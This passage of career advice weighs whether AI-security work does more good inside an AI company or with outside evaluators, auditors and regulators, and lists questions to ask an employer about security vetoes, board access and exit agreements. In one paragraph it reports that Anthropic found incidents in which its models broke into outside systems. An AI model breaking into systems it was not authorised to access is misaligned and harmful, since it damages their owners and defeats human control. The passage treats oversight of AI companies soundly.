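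An engineer might also end up helping to investigate a suspected leak by a colleague who had criticised the company. Some leak investigations protect dangerous secrets, and somebody has to do them. If she doesn't want that work, she needs to say so before she joins and be able to afford to leave. High pay and equity that vests over several years make leaving difficult. Carlsmith planned to live so that he could quit comfortably even if his Anthropic shares lost their value.

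### Would she have more leverage outside?

An outside evaluator can sometimes change what a company does without having authority over it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Preparing records for METR was enough to prompt this, without anyone at METR having to persuade an Anthropic executive.

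An evaluator can see only what the company agrees to show and can't fix a weak security control. An auditor who examines security directly could tell a board, for example, that 40 people have unnecessary access to the model weights. An engineer inside the company could remove that access herself if she were in charge of the system.

Regulators can reach every company at once, so no company has to fear slowing down alone. One well-drafted reporting rule could do more than years of internal proposals. But most people who work on a rule have little effect on its final wording, and the rule may take years to come into force. Governments pay less than AI companies and have trouble competing for staff, so a skilled applicant may be unusually hard to replace. 80,000 Hours lists the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the places to consider, along with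 smaller groups such as the SL5 Task Force.

Someone who is good at building security controls would probably make more difference inside a company, if it lets her build them. Someone whose main skill is finding what others have missed might do better outside, where her findings don't depend on a manager's approval.

### What to ask before accepting

80,000 Hours warns that managers at a company are likely to believe in it, so a candidate who relies on them will get a biased picture. She should ask people who have left the same questions, and ask the company for examples rather than principles.

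- *Who can overrule a security refusal?* A good answer gives the name of one person, who isn't responsible for the launch in question, and says that this person must record the reasons. "We reach consensus" usually means that the person with the deadline decides. She should also ask who may restart work that security staff have stopped.

- *When did security last delay a launch?* The best answer includes a rough date, the length of the delay and what had to change, for a problem that outsiders hadn't yet heard about. A manager who can't name the model can still say whether it waited two days or six weeks. If the only example followed a public break-in, she has learned how the company behaves when it is frightened. If there is no example at all, she should assume an adoption rate for delays near zero.

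- *Does the security team have direct access to the board?* Ideally, the CISO regularly meets directors without the chief executive in the room, and any employee can write to them without her manager's permission. She should ask when someone last used that route and what happened to the person. A diagram showing that the CISO "reports to the board" is much weaker evidence.

- *What may I say to outside evaluators?* The company should have a written list of forbidden subjects and somebody who answers doubtful cases quickly. She should check whether security weaknesses are on the list. Some terms are negotiable before the first day. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval to write about his work there but could otherwise write freely about AI, provided he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

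- *What would I have to sign when I leave?* A good company sends the documents before she accepts, with no ban on criticism and no threat to shares she has already earned. Asking current staff isn't enough. Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's exit agreements stopped people from even acknowledging that the agreements existed.

- *Could the job turn into something else?* The offer letter should describe the work, including how much time she would spend on products or on investigating colleagues, and what would happen if the team were reorganised. Companies do rearrange such teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that the company described the change to its Preparedness team as streamlining before a stock-market listing, though OpenAI says it never disbanded the team. A manager who says that nothing will change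 is guessing. One who explains how the last reorganisation affected the team, and which of its powers survived, gives her something to check with the people who left.
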